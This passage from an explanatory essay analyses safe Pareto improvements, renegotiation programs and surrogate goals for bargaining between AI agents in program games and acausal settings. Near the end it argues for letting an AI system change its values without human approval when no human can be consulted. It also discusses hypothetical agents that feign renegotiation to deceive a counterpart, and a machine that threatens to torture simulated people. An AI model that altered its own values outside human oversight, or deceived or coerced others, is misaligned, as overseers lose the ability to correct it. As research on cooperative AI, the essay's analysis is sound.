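To find out whether agents would choose such arrangements, DiGiovanni and his co-authors use *program games*, a formal version of the open-source games described earlier. One of their main sources for this framework is Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 paper on program equilibrium. Each player submits a program that takes the other player's program as input and returns an action. If the programs are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the first player's action is *p*₁(*p*₂) and the second player's is *p*₂(*p*₁). The players submit their programs at the same time, and every program must eventually stop, which rules out endless mutual simulation.

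Agents can clash even when they can read each other's code. In the main example from DiGiovanni and colleagues, two people have AI assistants arrange a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, Slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and Slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both people get 0. Each person suspects that the other's program will insist on its own favourite slot unless it faces a program that always insists, in which case it will give way. The best reply to such a program is to always insist, so both people submit programs that do this, and no meeting takes place.

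Each person chose the best program given their beliefs, but the beliefs were wrong. Economists call such a combination of choices and beliefs a *subjective equilibrium*. The concept fits commitment races better than Nash equilibrium, because agents that commit before modelling each other may well be wrong about each other.

A *renegotiation program* adds a step to an ordinary program, called its default. It first checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it runs its default. If so, it works out what would happen if the two defaults played each other, and looks up a replacement outcome that would leave neither player worse off. If both programs specify the same replacement, they carry it out. Otherwise they act as their defaults would have. In the meeting example, both programs could replace any failure to agree with Slot 3, so that each person gets 1 instead of 0.

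A player can gain from using such a program and never loses by it. If the counterpart doesn't renegotiate, the player's default runs as usual. If the counterpart renegotiates but specifies a different replacement, both defaults run. If the replacements match, both players do at least as well as before. The argument assumes that a counterpart that ends up not renegotiating with the player will treat the player's program exactly as it would have treated the default alone, so it won't punish the program for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that a player who expects the same payoff either way will choose to renegotiate.

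### The least each player can count on

Agents could replace any clash with many different outcomes. In the ten-unit game, A would like to replace it with a split of 8 for A and 2 for B, and B would like the reverse. If each program specifies its owner's favourite, the replacements don't match and both agents get nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the *SPI selection problem*, and it looks much like the bargaining problem the agents started with.

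DiGiovanni and colleagues solve part of this problem by letting each program accept a set of replacement outcomes, and this set can depend on the other program. If the two sets overlap, a fixed rule selects an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome there would make one player better off without hurting the other. Otherwise, the defaults run.

The players still have to use the same selection rule, but DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that the players have no reason to bargain over which one. If the players switched to another rule, they could still reach any of the same outcomes by changing their sets. Choosing a rule is therefore like choosing a programming language for a shared project, in that the players only need to make the same choice.

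Under some further assumptions, each agent gets at least its lowest payoff among the *efficient* outcomes, those where neither agent can do better without the other doing worse. These two lowest payoffs together form the *Pareto meet minimum*. In the ten-unit game with demands of 8, the efficient outcomes range from (8, 2) to (2, 8), so each agent gets at least 2.

Suppose the agents would otherwise clash and get 0 each. A adds to its set every outcome in which B gets exactly 2 and A gets between 2 and 8. B adds every outcome in which A gets exactly 2 and B gets between 2 and 8. Both agents add the outcome in which each gets 2, so they get 2 each without either having to predict which replacement the other would choose.

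A is willing to make these additions because none of them gives B more than yielding would, so B gains nothing by holding out. If A also accepted an even split, a B that would have settled for 2 might remove the outcome that gives it 2 from its set and hold out for 5. A could then lose 3 units.

The outcomes A adds must also depend on the counterpart. Suppose that, with some other B, the two sets would already have led to 4 for A and 1 for B. If A always accepted 2 for each, the selection rule might choose that instead, and A would lose 2 units. Against this B, A therefore adds only outcomes that give B 2 and A at least 4.

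The result assumes each player believes that nobody punishes a program for renegotiating, as before, and that if the player makes these additions, the counterpart will either not respond or respond only by accepting some of the added outcomes too. The selection rule must also be consistent, meaning that adding outcomes at least as good for everyone never makes it choose something worse for anyone. Under these assumptions, DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that replacing a program with its extended version never lowers a player's expected payoff. When every player does this, nobody falls below the Pareto meet minimum.

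#### Why the guarantee can't be higher

An outcome of two units each wastes six of the ten, so the agents might try to renegotiate again from there. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that even many rounds of renegotiation, each benefiting both agents, can leave them only slightly better off.

Suppose A believes that B will eventually let A have 7.9 units if A concedes a total of 0.1 above B's minimum of 2. A then spreads that 0.1 over the available rounds. If B has the same beliefs about A, they finish at about 2.1 each. Both improve their payoffs in every round, but each is waiting for a large concession that the other never makes. For almost any bargaining problem, however many rounds there are, some beliefs that satisfy the assumptions leave the players arbitrarily close to the minimum. Players with other beliefs can do better, but these assumptions alone don't guarantee a higher payoff.

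How much the guarantee is worth depends on the game. The table applies it to several versions of the ten-unit example.

| Game | Payoffs from a clash | Guaranteed payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible demand is 8 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Largest possible demand is 9 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| An agent can demand all ten units | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| An agent can demand all ten, and a clash is destructive | −5, −5 | 0, 0 |
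| B can use at most 5 units | 0, 0 | 5, 0 |

When an agent can demand everything, giving in completely is worth no more than no deal, so the guarantee adds nothing unless a clash also causes damage. The last row is the earlier bargain in which two standard rules of fairness conflicted. Every efficient deal there gives A at least 5, so the procedure saves half the surplus, but all of it goes to A.

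### Does a softer fallback invite harder demands?

Reducing the losses from a clash can also change the demands, which have been held fixed so far. An agent that knows it will lose little in a clash has less reason to avoid one. With the lottery in place, committing to 8 is better than waiting whatever the other country does. It brings 8 instead of 5 if the other country waits, and an average of 5 instead of 2 if the other country commits to 8. A country whose opponent would have yielded without the lottery now gets an average of 5 instead of 8, so it would want some assurance against this before agreeing to the lottery.

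A weaker fallback can leave both sides worse off. Suppose a clash gives each agent *v* units, where *v* is at most 2. If both agents randomise, the earlier calculation now gives each a probability of committing of

*p* = 3/(5 − *v*).

| Each agent's payoff in a clash | Chance that each commits | Chance of a clash | Average for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 36% | 3.2 |
| 1 | 75% | 56% | 2.75 |
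| 1.5 | 86% | 73% | 2.43 |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 2 |

Each clash does less harm, but clashes become so much more common that the agents lose overall. With the guaranteed fallback of 2, a committed agent can never do worse than one that waits, so both commit every time. This doesn't contradict the definition of an SPI, which compares outcomes for a given pair of original strategies. Here the agents changed their original strategies because they expected the fallback.

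DiGiovanni compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. An agent's counterpart may therefore agree to an SPI only if the agreement doesn't lead the agent to demand more. He describes two conditions the counterpart could impose. Under *participation independence*, the agent demands what it would have demanded if the counterpart hadn't taken part. Under *foreknowledge independence*, the agent demands what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that the counterpart wouldn't take part.

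An agent can satisfy participation independence and still fail the foreknowledge condition. For example, A might demand 6 from everyone because it expects most of them to renegotiate, although it would have demanded 5 if it had known that B wouldn't. If B demands 5 and doesn't renegotiate, A's higher demand causes a clash with no fallback. In program games, renegotiation programs satisfy participation independence automatically, because the players choose their programs independently and the programs keep their original demands. The agents in the table satisfy it too, since each commits at the same rate whether or not its own counterpart takes part. But they may all still commit more often because they expect counterparts to take part.

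DiGiovanni says the precise argument for requiring foreknowledge independence is less clear, though some researchers consider it important. The table gives one reason to want it. But an agent may find this condition hard to satisfy, because the agent has to set its demand as if it didn't know about a fallback it arranged itself.

The same fallback can also make it easier to refuse unfair demands. If B demands 8, A ordinarily loses 2 units by refusing. With a fallback of 2, A gets the same either way, so it can refuse every time. If B expects this, it does better to ask for 5. A less harmful clash helps both agents that hold out for a fair share and agents that hold out for more, so its effect on bargaining depends on which kind is more common.

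#### A flaw in the 2024 proof's assumptions

The guarantee assumes, among other things, that the counterpart will leave the rest of its set unchanged when offered the fallback. This has turned out to be harder to defend than it looked, because a player can foresee that the fallback makes holding out less risky. Suppose B would have accepted an even split because insisting on 8 risked getting nothing. If A offers the fallback to any program that renegotiates, B can remove the even split from its set and hold out for 8, knowing it will still get 2 if A refuses. B then risks 3 units instead of 5.

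DiGiovanni credits Lukas Finnveden with pointing this out. The proposed fix is for A to offer the fallback only if B doesn't bargain harder because of the offer. If B did bargain harder, it would lose the fallback that made doing so attractive. DiGiovanni thinks this should be straightforward but wrote in April 2026 that he still had to confirm it works formally.

### Both sides have to take part

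Renegotiation changes the outcome only if both programs include it. A program that only demands 8 cannot recognise a counterpart that would rather share the fallback, so two agents that commit hastily could lose all ten units even if both would have preferred to renegotiate. An agent that wants to use an SPI therefore has to allow for it when it commits to a demand.

An agent might also refuse to renegotiate in order to look tough. DiGiovanni notes that agents might set their demands using rough information, such as whether a counterpart uses SPIs at all, because they fear that studying it more closely would let it exploit them. Soto raised the same fear about learning from a counterpart's policy. If B treats willingness to renegotiate as a sign of weakness and demands more from anyone who shows it, A may do better by refusing. The Center on Long-Term Risk has since listed signalling aggressiveness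 as one of three reasons agents might not choose to renegotiate, along with the incentive to make higher demands and the SPI selection problem.

DiGiovanni suggests that surrogate goals might work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. That way, the successor making the demands has something to lose if others carry out their threats. If A fixes the demands first, knowing that threats will later target something it doesn't care about, it has little reason to be moderate. Agents could therefore face some pressure to set up safeguards early, even if they make their demands later.

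People could also rule out SPIs by accident. DiGiovanni imagines developers who forbid an AI system from changing its values without human approval, which is usually a sensible precaution. If a war between AI systems had killed everyone who could give approval, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot consult a human.

*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* sets out plans to look for cases where current models recommend commitments that would rule out SPIs, to study when agents would choose SPIs for themselves, and to prepare for AI systems to do more of this research. DiGiovanni reports that current models mostly reason poorly about SPIs, even with a lot of context, though they help with some tasks. He expects advanced AI systems to use SPIs by default but thinks this is too uncertain to justify ignoring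 the issue.

The agenda also treats the main theoretical result as provisional. The 2024 proof assumes that the players commit independently. DiGiovanni says unpublished work suggests the core argument doesn't depend on this, but he wants to check what happens when an agent can influence others by announcing its commitment first, since that is when an agent in a commitment race has the most to gain from being early.

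### When agents can only predict each other

Program games closely resemble acausal bargaining between agents that have complete copies of each other's programs. If A and B can both read those copies reliably, they could renegotiate without any contact.

Agents that predict each other only roughly can't do this as safely. Suppose A and B would both demand 8, and A claims only 2 because it believes that B will replace the clash with the fallback of 2 each. If A is wrong and B never renegotiates, A has yielded and B takes the other 8. Pretending to renegotiate is worth 8*e* to B, where *e* is the chance that A is fooled, and renegotiating honestly is worth 2. B therefore gains by pretending if it can fool A more than a quarter of the time.

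*In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* is optimistic about programs that check each other. The winning program in a 2016 competition run by DARPA, an American defence research agency, could analyse other software without its source code. The post describes programs that take a safe default action when they can't work out what the other will do. But in a bargain, the agents have to choose that default before they know whether the check will succeed, and yielding by default would reward counterparts that make themselves hard to analyse.

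When A checks B's program, it also has to work out what B would have demanded if A had offered no fallback. Otherwise A can't tell whether B raised its demand because of the fallback. DiGiovanni counts this ability to verify each other's counterfactual behaviour among the assumptions that still need work. In a program game, A can run B's program on a different input and see the result. But if B chose its whole program by predicting A, a different A might have led B to choose a different program, and running the existing one won't show this. A again has to ask what would have followed if a logical fact had been different. DiGiovanni hopes surrogate goals might avoid part of the problem, since a counterpart might only have to verify that an agent's goals have changed.

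Even if two agents in separate universes could do all this, the guarantee might not help them much. When T and S fail to agree on a rate of exchange, each goes without the other's favour. The efficient deals range from those that give nearly all the gains to T to those that give nearly all of them to S, so each agent is guaranteed only about what it would have had with no deal. The guarantee matters more when one agent threatens to do harm in its own universe, as when the paperclip machine threatened to torture simulated people. Giving in completely would be better for those people than the torture, so a fallback no worse than giving in would spare them the worst outcome, provided that the machine had also adopted the procedure.
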